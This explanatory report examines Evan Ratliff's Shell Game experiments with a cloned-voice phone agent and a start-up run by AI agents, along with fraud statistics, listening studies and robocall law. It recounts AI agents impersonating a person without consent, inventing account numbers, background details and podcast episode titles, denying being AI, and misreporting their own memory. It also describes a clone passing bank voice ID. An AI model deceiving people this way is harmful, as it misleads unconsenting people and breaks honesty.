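# Evan Ratliff's conclusions on AI impersonation, deception and AI agents replacing workers

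## Who Evan Ratliff is and how his AI impersonators worked

Evan Ratliff is an American journalist who writes about technology and crime. Since 2024 he has tested artificial intelligence by living with it and recording what happens in a podcast called *Shell Game*. In the first season he used software to clone his voice from recordings, then had the voice clone make and take phone calls as him. In the second he founded a start-up, HurumoAI, and staffed it with AI agents, which are programs that can pursue a goal using tools such as email or web search without needing instructions at each step. From these experiments he drew conclusions about phone fraud, trust in voices, the ethics of sending a machine in one's place, and companies that sell software as staff. How far those conclusions hold depends a good deal on how he built the systems.

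Ratliff has written for *Wired*, *The New Yorker* and *Bloomberg Businessweek*. His 2019 book, *The Mastermind*, follows Paul Le Roux, an encryption programmer who became a drug and arms trafficker, and his podcast *Persona* investigates the French-Israeli swindler Gilbert Chikli. In August 2009 he took on a false identity for a *Wired* contest that offered $5,000 to anyone who could find him within a month. He cut and dyed his hair, sold his car and printed business cards in the name of James Gatz, but a group of readers caught him in New Orleans on 8 September. In *Quality Assurance* (2024), the first episode of his later podcast *Shell Game*, he calls the AI clone of his voice "sort of the opposite" of that stunt, since this time he would put extra versions of himself into the world.

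He had also co-founded and run a real start-up, Atavist, which published a magazine and built software with money from venture capitalists. The magazine survives, but the technology side "kind of fizzled out", he wrote in a *Wired* article excerpted by the blog (Roughly) Daily. He told the investor Rana el Kaliouby in *Can an AI agent be your CEO?*, an episode of the podcast Pioneers of AI, that he found managing people hard, left when the company was sold and swore never to start another. He changed his mind in early 2025, when the technology industry was talking about the year of the agent and a billion-dollar company with only one human.

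The first season's six episodes ran from 9 July to 13 August 2024. The second season's eight episodes began on 12 November 2025, and a bonus episode followed in February 2026.

### The voice agent of season one

Ratliff made his first voice clone with software from ElevenLabs, the leading company in the field. This "instant" clone cost five dollars a month and required a few minutes of audio. A "professional" clone cost twenty dollars and required at least half an hour; he uploaded several hours of studio recordings from podcasts he had hosted. A voice clone alone only reads typed text aloud. To make it converse, he connected it to a phone line and a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. The industry calls this combination a voice agent.

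When the other person on a call speaks, a transcription program turns the sound into text, a language model writes a reply, and the cloned voice speaks it. The program then waits for the next sound. Ratliff first built this system from browser plugins and audio-routing software, which took him hours on message boards and broke easily. After a couple of months he moved to Vapi, a platform for call centres and software developers, which ran the same steps faster, allowed almost any number of calls at once and provided a recording and transcript of each. The language model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, as Albergotti reported in *Journalist Evan Ratliff’s new podcast spotlights the deceptive power of AI voice* (2024).

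The voice has no part in deciding what to say. For example, during one early call to customer service, the language model hit a limit on Ratliff's account, and his cloned voice told the representative that he had reached the current usage cap for GPT-4.

Each step depends on the one before, so the waits add up to latency, the delay before the agent answers. Ratliff puts the gap between turns in human conversation at 200 to 500 milliseconds, and that of a slow voice agent at up to 3,000. With advice from hobbyists on YouTube and Discord, he got his own agent's delay down to between 800 and 1,200 milliseconds, still outside the human range. Delays also cause interruptions, because the agent may start answering one remark after the other person has begun another. To help disguise the agent, Vapi had a setting that added "um" and "uh" to its speech and another that made it murmur "yeah" while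 the other person talked. But Albergotti, a technology reporter who called to interview Ratliff and got the clone, found that the delays made it fairly obvious he was talking to a machine.

Turning speech into text also loses tone, so the clone responded only to the words. In May 2024 OpenAI announced a model that would take in sound directly, with shorter delays and some ability to detect emotion. Months later, according to Radiolab's *Shell Game* (2024), the company had still not released it to outside platforms such as Vapi.

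The clone's responses depended first on the prompt, the written instructions that tell a model what role to play and what to do. For the customer-service calls, Ratliff told it little more than that it was Evan, that it was calling a company with a problem, and that it could choose the problem. The model made up the other details, such as the surname Smith, a slow internet connection and the ZIP code 90210. It gave the account number 123456789 and, when the representative couldn't find that account, changed the number to 987654321.

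Ratliff calls this confabulation, meaning a plausible answer invented where knowledge or memory is missing. He takes the word from research on brain damage. A patient who cannot remember breakfast may say "eggs" because eggs are a common breakfast food. The clones confabulate because the system works by predicting what a person would say next. People who call about an account have an account number, so the system generates one. In a later episode of Shell Game, Ratliff described his clones as "world-class bullshitters".

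Ratliff also used prompts to set the clone's temperament. On a line he opened for scam calls, he told it to be enthusiastic, so it acted as if it wanted whatever the caller was selling, as he explained in Marketplace's *Can AI accurately simulate a human?* (2024). He used other prompts to correct unwanted behavior. For reasons he never worked out, the clone tended to act like a customer-service representative, and he eventually told it not to.

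Ratliff later wrote a long biography of himself for the clone's sessions with a therapist, and left it attached when the clone called friends and colleagues. The clone could now correctly mention that he had known one friend since junior high school, but it still made things up. It told the therapist that a previous therapist had noticed a tendency towards perfectionism. None had, though Ratliff could see how the model might have got the idea from what he had written about his work. If anything, the biography made the inventions harder to spot. Only someone who knew Ratliff's life could catch a false memory told in his voice among a dozen true ones, whereas a false account number fails as soon as somebody looks it up.

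### The agents of HurumoAI

Ratliff began building the company in June 2025 with Maty Bohacek, a Stanford undergraduate and published AI researcher who became the show's technical adviser. Its five AI employees were agents presented as staff, with names, job titles and personalities. Kyle Law and Megan Flores were the co-founders. Law was chief executive, and Flores ran sales and marketing. A head of human resources, a chief technology officer and an employee named Tyler ranked below them. Ratliff had liked Tyler's southern accent in the ElevenLabs catalogue, but Tyler had no work because the company had nothing to sell.

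To make them, Ratliff and Bohacek combined several commercial products. The Online Journalism Awards entry for *Shell Game* lists Lindy, a platform for building agents, the voice-agent platform Retell AI, and ElevenLabs. The agents could phone, email, text, chat on Slack and appear on video. Ratliff changed the language models behind them as he experimented. By the time he recorded Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), an interview with Spencer Greenberg, he mostly used Anthropic's Claude for conversation, and sometimes an older, cheaper Gemini model for small decisions such as whether an email needed a reply.

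Ratliff and Bohacek had wondered at first whether the agents might build the company on their own within a week, but the agents did nothing without a trigger, such as a calendar alert, an incoming email or a Slack message. Once Ratliff set up triggers, the agents could keep replying to each other, because one agent's message triggered another. If somebody asked about the weekend, one agent would report a hike, a second would praise the trail and a third would join in, and the exchange could continue until the Lindy account ran out of credit. Ratliff learned to write limits into the prompts, and Bohacek wrote a script for meetings that gave each agent a fixed number of turns and ended the meeting when any agent went over.

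Like the voice clone, the agents worked with text, so they could not tell who was speaking on a three-way phone call. Everyone, including Ratliff, had to begin by saying their name. This explains some of the comedy in the recordings, where Kyle repeatedly interrupts with "This is Kyle".

Memory was the hardest part. At first, nothing carried over between platforms, so an agent on the phone had no access to what it had just written in an email. For example, soon after Ratliff and his co-founders had settled on the name HurumoAI, Megan told him she was having doubts about "DataSync". Bohacek helped Ratliff build a memory document for each agent, a Google Doc that stored everything the agent had said and done. The agent consulted it in each new conversation. By February 2026, Kyle's was about 300 pages long.

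Ratliff says the solution was crude. The file was a single block of text in date order, not a database, and neither he nor Bohacek could be sure which parts an agent would draw on in a given conversation. He told Pioneers of AI that an agent was like a brilliant teenager with no memory, who arrives at work with a notebook of everything that has happened there and leafs through it before each exchange. Ratliff could also go in at night and change the notebook, and he said of this arrangement, "That's not learning."

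### How an invention became a memory

The memory document had a worse fault: it recorded inventions along with events. Kyle's education is the clearest example. Ratliff's prompt described a start-up type who was thinking of co-founding a company, but it didn't mention a university. When Ratliff phoned Kyle and asked about its background, the model made up the sort of past such a founder might have, with a Stanford education and two earlier start-ups, one of them in financial technology. The system saved that conversation in Kyle's memory document. The next time anyone asked, the agent found Stanford in the document and repeated it, and the system saved that conversation too.

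Each round left another copy of the claim in the agent's memory, making it more likely that the agent would draw on a passage containing it. The model had first guessed to fill a gap, but from then on it was accurately reporting a false record, so anyone who checked its answer against its memory would have found that they matched. R&D World describes the same pattern across the company, where anything an agent fabricated became a permanent fact in its memory.

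In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff estimated that about 10 percent of what the agents told him was made up. He based this on his impression from working with them rather than on a count.

The agents were also unreliable when describing themselves. Kyle told el Kaliouby that it remembered nothing from past discussions, even though it had a 300-page record of them. The season-one clone had told Albergotti that it ran on GPT-3.

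### Ratliff's stance, and his warning about prompts

"I'm not really pro or anti," Ratliff told Clearer Thinking; he is "always skeptical". He thinks AI is extraordinarily powerful, and was delighted to get a working app without writing a line of code. He keeps it out of his own writing because he would rather do the work himself. Part of his scepticism comes from having covered the subject for so long, which he admits biases him. In 2001 he first interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known person warning that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky told him that the singularity, the point at which machines outstrip human intelligence, was five years away.

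He also says that he never predicts anything, since a journalist's job is to describe. But in the Pioneers of AI interview he disclaimed predictions and then forecast "epic disasters" at companies that give agents too much autonomy. Albergotti doubted whether the questions in *Shell Game* would still matter in five or ten years, given how fast the models were improving. That doesn't undermine Ratliff's method, because he wanted to know what the systems could do at the time. By early 2026 he was already calling the HurumoAI set-up nearly obsolete, so his findings should be read with their dates in mind.

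Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that anyone who reads about a striking AI experiment without seeing its prompt does not "really know what's happening". His example was Anthropic's test in which a model ran a vending machine and went astray. Anthropic had not published the full prompt, he said, so an outsider could not tell how much of the result was the model's own behaviour and how much was "a stage play". Models respond to very small changes in wording. A passing mention of philosophy in the instructions may be enough to turn a long conversation between two agents towards mysticism.

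Kyle's manner is weak evidence of how a language model behaves when someone makes it chief executive. Listeners know the agent as a caricature of a Silicon Valley founder, aggressive and constantly interrupting. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Ratliff said he had given Kyle only "a very basic role", but he told el Kaliouby that he had also written something to the effect that Kyle was up at 6 a.m., checked the markets and got to work. He was quoting even this much of the prompt from memory. Kyle was soon calling itself a "rise and grind" kind of guy, and the memory document reinforced this, as it had the claim to a Stanford degree. Megan ran on the same underlying model and was milder. The Stanford claim is better evidence about language models, because nobody had put it in the prompt and Megan made it too.

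Ratliff also had to make good radio. He states in the first episode that all the calls are real and that he did not cut silences or enhance the audio to make them more convincing. But he made far more calls than he could use, and before Kyle's interview with el Kaliouby he confessed that, for the sake of the story, he rather hoped the agent would mess it up. None of this casts doubt on what the systems managed to do, since a clone that got through a call with a stranger did so whatever its instructions were. However, explanations of why an agent was pushy, eager or obliging cannot be separated from what Ratliff had told it to be.

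## A voice clone that answers scam calls, and what it shows about fraud and trust

After a couple of months of customer-service calls, Ratliff began to worry that he was wasting the time of people who had to stay on the line. He minded less about wasting scammers' time. He didn't want them to have his own number, so he got a new one from Vapi, the platform that ran his clone, and tried to get it onto their lists. In Shell Game's *Me and My Scammer* (2024), he describes entering the number in free raffles, applying for insurance quotes, signing up for digital coupons and having the clone ring numbers he had found online for common scams. The calls started after about a week. In FARSIGHT's *is anyone there?*, an interview he gave after the first season, he said the line got 30 or 40 calls a day. It was still running in February 2026, when the clone mostly answered scammers.

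Many of the calls had two stages. In one, a man calling himself Matthew offered a hospital insurance plan and asked about the clone's age, health and ZIP code, and whether it had a bank account. He then transferred it to a "product specialist" named Isaac, whose job was to close the deal. Isaac became suspicious when the clone gave its age as 45 and its birth date as December 1977, which would have made it 46. A home-warranty seller noticed nothing and carefully took down the spelling of Ratliff. A woman calling herself Brittany asked whether she was talking to a robot, and the clone admitted it was an AI, although Ratliff had instructed it not to.

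Some of the callers were voice agents too. One introduced itself as Steve Wilson and, moments later, as Steve Brown, while about 20 seconds of office noise looped in the background. It asked about the clone's income, decided that the clone qualified for health benefits and offered to transfer it to a department that could help. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that by 2026, scam calls to his line often opened with an AI, which then handed the call to a human.

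This makes business sense. Scammers already used recordings to narrow the pool of victims, but a voice agent can also ask questions and respond to the answers, at any hour and on many lines at once. The human staff then speak only to people who have shown some interest. Ratliff's phone line is good evidence that scammers work this way, but not of how common the practice is, because he had planted the number where scammers would find it and he gave no count of the AI callers.

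### Consent boxes and voice ID

Ratliff recently made a voice clone for somebody else from a minute or two of audio and connected it to a phone line, all in about 15 minutes. Asked on Clearer Thinking what stops people from cloning a voice without permission, he said, "No, nothing. I mean conscience, I guess." For a quick clone, ElevenLabs asks the user to tick a box confirming that the speaker has consented. Its check for professional clones is stronger. When Ratliff's father made one, in Shell Game's *The Future Isn't Real* (2024), he had 15 seconds to read a sentence aloud so that the company could compare his voice with the uploaded recordings. But a scammer can use the quick version or one of the many services that, according to Ratliff, have only a tick box or no controls at all.

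After the first season he also tried the clone on his own bank account, and it passed voice ID, the security check that identifies customers by their voices. A reporter had already got past the check at Lloyds Bank with a synthetic copy of his own voice, as Schneier (2023) noted in *Fooling a Voice Authentication System with an AI-Generated Voice*. Both men were breaking into their own accounts and could copy as much of their own speech as they liked, whereas a thief might have only a clip from social media. The two tests show that voice ID can fail, but not how often it does or how banks have changed their checks since.

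Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, suggested that voice ID was "basically dead". Ratliff was more cautious. He called it an arms race and said banks were probably using AI to detect clones. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) report that their detection software correctly sorted real and synthetic clips 94.5 percent of the time, far better than their human listeners. Accuracy fell to about 84 percent on some newer kinds of speech generator, and they warn that detectors often fail on unfamiliar systems. Even at 94.5 percent, the software gets about one clip in 18 wrong, which would mean many mistakes for a bank with millions of customers.

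### A golden age of scamming

Ratliff calls voice cloning "the most effective scamming technology that's perhaps ever been invented", and thinks we are living in the golden age of scamming for several reasons. Scam compounds, some staffed by people whom traffickers have tricked and imprisoned, can keep calling until somebody falls for it. Criminals in one part of the world can easily reach victims in another, and the authorities struggle to investigate and prosecute them. Scammers also have more ways to reach people. When Ratliff lived in San Francisco, the scam he knew best was a man who kept coming round asking for five dollars for gas. Now people get calls and texts from their banks all the time, and any of these may be fake.

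None of these reasons depends on cloning. The compounds run on cheap or forced human labor, and a fake text from a bank needs no voice. Greenberg's own example was misdialing his bank by one digit and reaching a scammer who had bought that number. Ratliff could therefore be right about the golden age but wrong about how much voice cloning contributes to it.

Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, up 26 percent from the year before, according to an account of the FBI's annual figures by PPC Land, a marketing news site. Investment fraud was the largest category, at $8.6 billion. The FBI attributes much of the cryptocurrency investment fraud to organized groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked workers, which fits Ratliff's description. Stolen money is hard to get back. An FBI team that works with banks to freeze stolen transfers stopped $679 million in 2025,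 about 3 percent of reported losses.

In 2025 the FBI also began counting complaints that mentioned AI, so there is no trend to examine yet. There were 22,364 that year, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 percent of all reported losses. Investment fraud made up $632 million of this. "Distress scams", in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, made up just over $5 million, or roughly one dollar in every 4,000 that victims reported losing. Criminals also use cloned voices to impersonate chief executives and advertise fake investments, so the total losses from voice cloning are higher. The published categories don't separate those losses from the ones that involved AI-written messages or fake video.

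### The cloned relative

People seem to fear the distress scam more than any other use of voice cloning. In the version Ratliff describes, a grandparent gets a call from someone with a familiar voice, who claims to have been arrested and to have only a few seconds to talk. A supposed lawyer then asks for bail money, and the victim buys gift cards, transfers money or even hands a bag of cash to somebody who pulls up outside the house.

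Ratliff is certain that scammers use cloned voices for this, but he admits that the evidence of how often they do is "mostly anecdotal". He follows cases through Google News alerts, and in 2024 he was openly sceptical of some of them. He suspected that many callers were just pretending to be a grandchild without cloning a voice, since a frightened grandparent may imagine the resemblance.

The same doubt applies to the FBI's $5 million. The bureau labels a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI, so the figure depends on what victims believe happened to them. The true figure could be much higher, because someone who never realized that the voice was synthetic won't mention AI. The FBI itself thinks that many victims of investment fraud don't realize AI was involved. However, someone who spoke to a human impersonator may also wrongly report a clone.

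A larger estimate doesn't resolve this, since it also puts AI's share of losses at about 4 percent. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America adjusted the FBI's data to account for unreported crimes and estimated that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025. The share stays the same because the group's figures for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's.

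### Whom the clone fooled

Ratliff's wife knew at once that the clone wasn't him, and laughed. Most of his friends and colleagues weren't fooled for long, but they often didn't realize immediately that they were talking to an AI. "They just knew something was wrong," he told Radiolab. Several friends said the clone was too enthusiastic to be him. One mistook its enthusiasm for sarcasm, then wondered whether Ratliff was on drugs, had been kidnapped or was having a mental breakdown, but didn't guess that the voice was an AI.

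Strangers had less evidence that they were talking to a clone. Ratliff told FARSIGHT that they may have found him odd, but he thought most believed he was human. He was less confident in August 2024, when he told Marketplace that people worked it out most of the time, particularly those who knew him, although some had talked to the clone for as long as half an hour without realizing. These are impressions, and it's hard to see how he could have counted, since a person who suspects the truth may carry on politely anyway.

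Ratliff thinks "fooled" may be the wrong word. People start out trusting a voice on the phone, and they keep treating it as human as long as it behaves roughly as they expect. Interviewees who were expecting a journalist's call answered the clone's polite questions. A therapist noticed the clone's odd delivery and assumed the client was anxious.

Ratliff also invited the public to call a number and share their opinions of AI, with the clone asking the questions. Most callers never noticed. One man said he didn't want to live in a world where he couldn't tell whether something was human, and a minute later asked, "Wait, is this AI right now?" Another caller, Stephanie, said the voice sounded a little filtered. The clone replied that we all wear different masks, a line Ratliff had put in its prompt. Stephanie hung up, then called back to apologize in case she had offended it.

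### What listening tests add

Controlled experiments support Ratliff's impression of how strangers respond to voice clones. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington and colleagues (2025) played people pairs of clips and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener said yes in 83 percent of trials. The figure was 11 percent for two different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't just saying yes every time. When asked whether a single voice was AI-generated, they were right only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

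But the speakers were strangers to them. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, another 2025 study that used unfamiliar voices, points out that people have detailed and robust memories of how partners and friends sound, and may be harder to fool with a clone of someone they know well. Ratliff's wife and friends fit that suggestion. Slight familiarity may not help much. In an experiment described in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), listeners heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and recognized the clone only 37 percent of the time.

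This offers parents and grandparents little reassurance. Ratliff's friends had whole conversations in which to notice the clone's delays and strange enthusiasm. In a scam call, a grandchild's cloned voice may cry and say only a sentence or two before a supposed lawyer, who can be a human scammer, takes over.

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested voices in conditions closer to a real scam. They had human speakers and commercial AI voices read the openings of four scam calls, each 10 to 15 seconds long. Listeners correctly identified whether the speaker was human or AI only 37.5 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. They relied on pauses and filler words, but both versions had the same scripted "ums", much like those Vapi added to Ratliff's clone. With only 22 listeners and 16 clips, the exact percentage means little. The AI voices were also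 stock voices rather than clones of particular people.

Müller and Choong ran a much larger test, an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments. Players recognized 71 percent of fake clips, almost the same as in a similar game in 2021, but only 61 percent of those from commercial services such as ElevenLabs. The share of genuine recordings they correctly accepted changed more, falling from 73 percent in 2021 to 64 percent. Müller and Choong conclude that the main danger may be a loss of trust in real speech. The players were volunteers, though, and some of the drop may be due to the genuine recordings, which came from different collections than in 2021.

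One of Ratliff's friends had a similar experience. When Ratliff himself phoned after the clone's call, the friend was only about 90 percent sure he was talking to the real Ratliff. The friend still had doubts a month later.

### The cost of suspicion

Ratliff covers criminals for a living and describes himself as relatively paranoid. He often checks a message that looks suspicious and finds that it was normal. The next time, he may not bother to check, and he thinks this is how a careful person eventually gets fooled.

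The results of the listening game show why checking by ear is so tiring. Suppose one call in 100 uses a fake voice, and somebody judges calls as well as the players judged clips. In 1,000 calls she would catch seven of the ten fakes, but she would also suspect about 355 of the 990 genuine callers, or roughly 50 for every fake she catches. In practice she would soon become less suspicious than the players, who knew that about half their clips were fake, because she would know that nearly all her callers were real. She would then miss more of the fakes.

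Asking a trick question can expose an impersonator better than listening to the voice. When a supposed grandson phones Ratliff's wife's grandmother, she asks whether it is her grandson Fred. If the caller says yes, she tells him that she has no grandson Fred and hangs up. A language model may be especially bad at this test because it tends to go along with whatever it hears. In 2024 an old friend teased Ratliff's clone about a basketball game against someone called Hoyt, and the clone replied that it remembered Hoyt well. A perfect copy of her grandson's voice would not help a scammer answer the grandmother's question, though researching the family could.

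## Sending an AI stand-in to people who have not agreed to it

Few people would say Ratliff owed the truth to the scammers who called his line, since they were trying to rob whoever answered. But most of the others who spoke to his voice clone had done nothing to invite it. He used it on customer-service staff, a therapist, colleagues and, finally, relatives who knew nothing about it. He told Radiolab that the family calls made him most uncomfortable. According to Podcast Review's *Shell Game Unpacks AI with Humor and Humanity*, friends and family reacted in ways that ranged from amusement to fear and anger.

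### The calls

The customer-service staff had the least chance of understanding what was happening. Both the customer and the problem they were trying to fix were invented. Christie, who answered calls for the card company Discover in Chicago, asked for the caller's full name. The clone gave a false surname and said it had a credit card with the company. On other calls it made up addresses, card details and Social Security numbers.

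Ratliff found the therapist, whom he calls by the pseudonym Rebecca, on the online therapy platform BetterHelp and paid roughly $90 a session. He didn't tell her that her client would be an AI. In the first session, the clone never got past the phone menu. For the second, Ratliff stayed on the line with his microphone muted to help it through, and sweated through his shirt as he listened. The clone went beyond the biography he had written for it and confessed to problems he didn't think he had. Rebecca patiently kept the conversation going despite its interruptions and clichés, asked where its perfectionism came from, and gave it affirmations to stick up around its house.

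Ratliff attended the third session himself, by video, to explain and apologize. Rebecca was unnerved but not angry. She told him she had noticed little wrong in the first half of the clone's session. As the delays and odd phrasing accumulated, she guessed that her client was too uncomfortable to speak and was typing answers for a bot to read out. She decided to challenge herself to work with this anxious person, and took care to say nothing that might put him off therapy. Before they finished, she urged him to return to therapy if he ever wanted it, even with somebody else. The clone got through the session largely because Rebecca was good at her job. A therapist who accused a strange-sounding client of being a machine would risk insulting a real person in distress.

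From April 2024, Ratliff also used the clone for work calls, with a prompt that gave the other person's name and what he wanted from them. The clone asked Seyward Darby, a former colleague at the *Atavist* magazine, to put the trailer for *Shell Game* in her podcast's feed. She agreed, then asked what this weird recording was, said it was "mildly terrifying" and hung up. A call to Chris Giovinazzo, a lawyer and old friend, went much better. He had already met an earlier version and recognized this one at once, but he played along and answered its legal question while Ratliff sat outside, having lunch and reading a book.

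The clone also interviewed Nikhil Gupta, the chief executive of Vapi, for 15 minutes. It covered most of what Ratliff had planned to ask but missed chances to follow up. Gupta realized almost immediately that he was talking to an AI. Ratliff phoned him straight afterwards to apologize, and they discussed some of the same topics again.

In the interview with Reed Albergotti, a technology reporter at the news site Semafor, the clone was the one being interviewed. Albergotti soon worked out what had happened and asked whether he was going to get the real Evan. The clone told him that he was already talking to the real Evan, who was saving the AI for the podcast. It then listed the titles of all six episodes. The clone had only rough summaries of the episodes, and Ratliff later told listeners that the titles were "entirely fabricated".

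Ratliff later texted Albergotti to check the facts, and Albergotti wrote that he wasn't totally sure those messages came from the real Ratliff either. A less suspicious reporter might have published what the clone made up as Ratliff's own statements.

### What the calls cost in time

Ratliff estimates that he lost close to 90 percent of the time the clone might have saved him to correcting what it had said, apologizing to many of the people it had called, and asking their permission to use the recordings. He concluded that the case for using it to save time was "pretty limited", at least for him.

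The 90 percent figure is a guess made in conversation, and it applies to an unusual job. Most people who sent a clone to a meeting would have no recording to clear for broadcast. Part of the 90 percent also comes from Ratliff feeling that he needed to apologize, and someone who didn't feel that way would save more time. Someone who told people in advance that they would be talking to an AI would have less to apologize for. They would still have to find and correct its mistakes, though, and Ratliff often learned what the clone had said only when he went through the recording.

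### Ratliff's defence

Ratliff admits that he broke a basic rule of journalism. He told FARSIGHT that reporters are supposed to tell people who they are and where they are from before asking questions, but he had presented people with something that was meant to be him and wasn't. He had faced the same problem in 2009, when he went into hiding for *Wired*. He and the magazine considered whether he could lie to everyone he met for the sake of the story, and decided that he could.

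Ratliff also went back to people afterwards. He says they usually told him that the whole thing was insane but they were happy to be in it. Only Rebecca held anything back, asking him not to use their follow-up conversation. He wanted awkward calls because he thought people spent plenty of time discussing political deepfakes and too little discussing the everyday encounters they would soon have with AI agents. He wanted to capture the discomfort of those encounters before they became common.

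Some reviewers called the show mean-spirited for tricking minimum-wage workers. "I think that's a valid criticism, but I don't feel bad about it," Ratliff told FARSIGHT, adding that he mostly hears it from people who stopped after the first episode. He doesn't think the calls harmed anyone. As he sees it, each worker spent two minutes with what seemed to be a difficult customer, on a day when perhaps ten real ones had screamed at them.

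He is probably right that the harm to any one worker was slight. But the comparison with angry customers doesn't excuse it, because an angry customer usually has a problem that the worker is there to solve. Permission given afterwards doesn't settle the matter either, because by then the call has happened and people can decide only whether to appear in the show. Rebecca could keep her last conversation with Ratliff off the air, but she had already spent an hour counselling his software. He doesn't say whether the people he went back to included call-centre staff like Christie, who had given only her first name and her city. He has been consistent, as the 2009 story shows, but that doesn't make him right.

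The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, sets a stricter test in its code of ethics, which says journalists should avoid undercover methods unless open ones will not produce information that is vital to the public. Ratliff's first calls to strangers come closest to passing. He could not have found out whether strangers would take a clone for a human if he had warned them first, and the answer mattered to the public because scammers and companies were already starting to use the same technology. But a few calls would have answered the question, and he kept ringing customer-service lines for a couple of months. If the later calls were mainly meant to improve the clone, he could have practised on friends who had agreed to help.

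The therapy session is harder to defend. Few people are likely to send a clone to therapy in their place, so the public had less need to know whether it would work. Ratliff could also have asked a therapist to agree beforehand to see an AI client at some unannounced point in a series of sessions, which would have kept most of the surprise. He paid for Rebecca's time, but BetterHelp presents itself as a response to a shortage of therapists, and someone else could have used the appointment.

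The Semafor call was unjustified for another reason. Ratliff took the interview because he wanted publicity, and an exception for undercover reporting hardly covers giving false information to another reporter, even if the tape later made a good scene in episode five. Albergotti was well equipped to see through the deception, which kept the harm small, but Ratliff couldn't have counted on that.

### The robocall ruling

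Ratliff really was worried about the legal question his clone asked Giovinazzo. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls in the United States, issued a ruling on robocalls made with AI. Ratliff told listeners that the FCC had declared them all "illegal, period", and he was making a lot of AI calls.

This overstates the ruling. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that a 1991 law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, applies to AI voices, including clones. Under that law, a caller who uses an "artificial or prerecorded voice" must have the other person's prior express consent, except in an emergency or where the FCC has made an exemption. An AI call can therefore be legal with consent. Ratliff's mistake is easy to make, since the FCC headed its own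 press release "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal".

Giovinazzo thought that Ratliff was probably within the law because he wasn't selling anything, but sensibly advised him to be careful. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), the law prohibits all non-emergency prerecorded calls to mobile phones without consent, whether or not the caller is selling something, and the FCC treats AI voices in the same way. The FCC also refused to exempt technology claimed to be as good as a live agent, which is roughly what Ratliff had built. If his clone rang friends on their mobiles, those calls came closer to breaking the law than Giovinazzo suggested, though Ratliff could have argued that friends who gave him their numbers had agreed to hear from him. The customer-service calls were safer, because businesses have little protection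 against automated calls to their landlines.

The FCC's ruling has carried less weight since 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that federal district courts must interpret the 1991 law themselves and need not follow the FCC's reading. Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* (2026) describes one result, in which an appeals court rejected the FCC's demand for written consent to prerecorded sales calls because the law contains no such requirement. The need for some form of consent is less in doubt. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) argues that it still applies to AI voices, and in 2023, before the FCC ruled, another appeals court described an artificial voice as including one that AI produces.

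Political callers may get an exception. Swenson's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported that the Club for Growth, a conservative group, had asked the FCC to let political callers use AI voices in calls to mobile phones without the recipients' consent. The group said this would help campaigns reach more voters, including in more languages. Opponents feared a flood of misleading calls and pointed to 2024, when thousands of New Hampshire voters heard a clone of Joe Biden's voice suggest that they skip the primary. The request was still pending on 20 October 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

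People may also consent to a call without knowing that the caller is an AI. FCC rules require an artificial-voice message to begin by stating who is responsible for it, and the clone's usual opening, "Hello, it's Evan", arguably did that. A bill before Congress in May 2026 would also require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human.

### Kyle on LinkedIn

Ratliff was more open in season two. He told Scientific American that everyone who applied for a job at HurumoAI knew they would be working with AI agents. He wanted to know what such a workplace would feel like, and he could learn that without fooling anyone. This weakens part of his defence of the first season. He needed secrecy to find out whether people would notice the clone, but people can feel uncomfortable around an AI even when they know what it is.

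The agents' dealings with outsiders were less clear-cut. Kyle, the AI chief executive, emailed investors, pitching the company as the world's first start-up co-founded and led by AI. An investor could easily read that without realizing that an AI had written the email. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that Kyle occasionally denied being an AI, even though this was recorded in its memory document.

Ratliff also told the agents to set up profiles on LinkedIn, whose terms don't allow bots. The site soon banned all of them except Kyle, which was excellent at writing LinkedIn posts. One post began by saying that hiring was easy and keeping people was hard, while another said that hiring was hard. Kyle gained more than 300 connections, and Ratliff thinks most, but not all, of them knew it was an AI.

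Ratliff says LinkedIn's marketing department had heard *Shell Game* and invited him to give a talk about AI agents. The staff were fans of Kyle, so they asked for Kyle too. The two spoke by video to what Ratliff thinks were more than 500 employees, and he says LinkedIn banned Kyle the next day. His account makes the company look foolish, though the people who invited Kyle may have had nothing to do with the people who enforce the rules.

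Ratliff objects to the word "trick". LinkedIn called Kyle's activity inauthentic engagement, but Ratliff doesn't think the platform was authentic to begin with, and he reckons that half its users already write their posts with AI. This is a fair complaint about the posts but a less convincing defence of the profile. People who connect with the author of an AI-written post are still connecting with a real person who can answer for it. Some of Kyle's connections didn't know that he wasn't a real person.

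Ratliff partly concedes this. He admits that he doesn't care about LinkedIn posts, and that people who do care might object to Kyle for the same reasons he objects to AI in journalism and literature.

### Deciding what to hand over

Ratliff takes a similar view of ordinary use. He thinks it's unrealistic to say that nobody should use AI to write or speak for them, and he is reluctant to criticize people who hand over tasks he would keep. He used to insist on transcribing his own interviews, but now he is often glad to let software do it. He worries about "idle outsourcing", when people accept help simply because a button has appeared in their email. He hopes the spread of these tools will push people to work out which parts of their work and relationships they want to keep for themselves.

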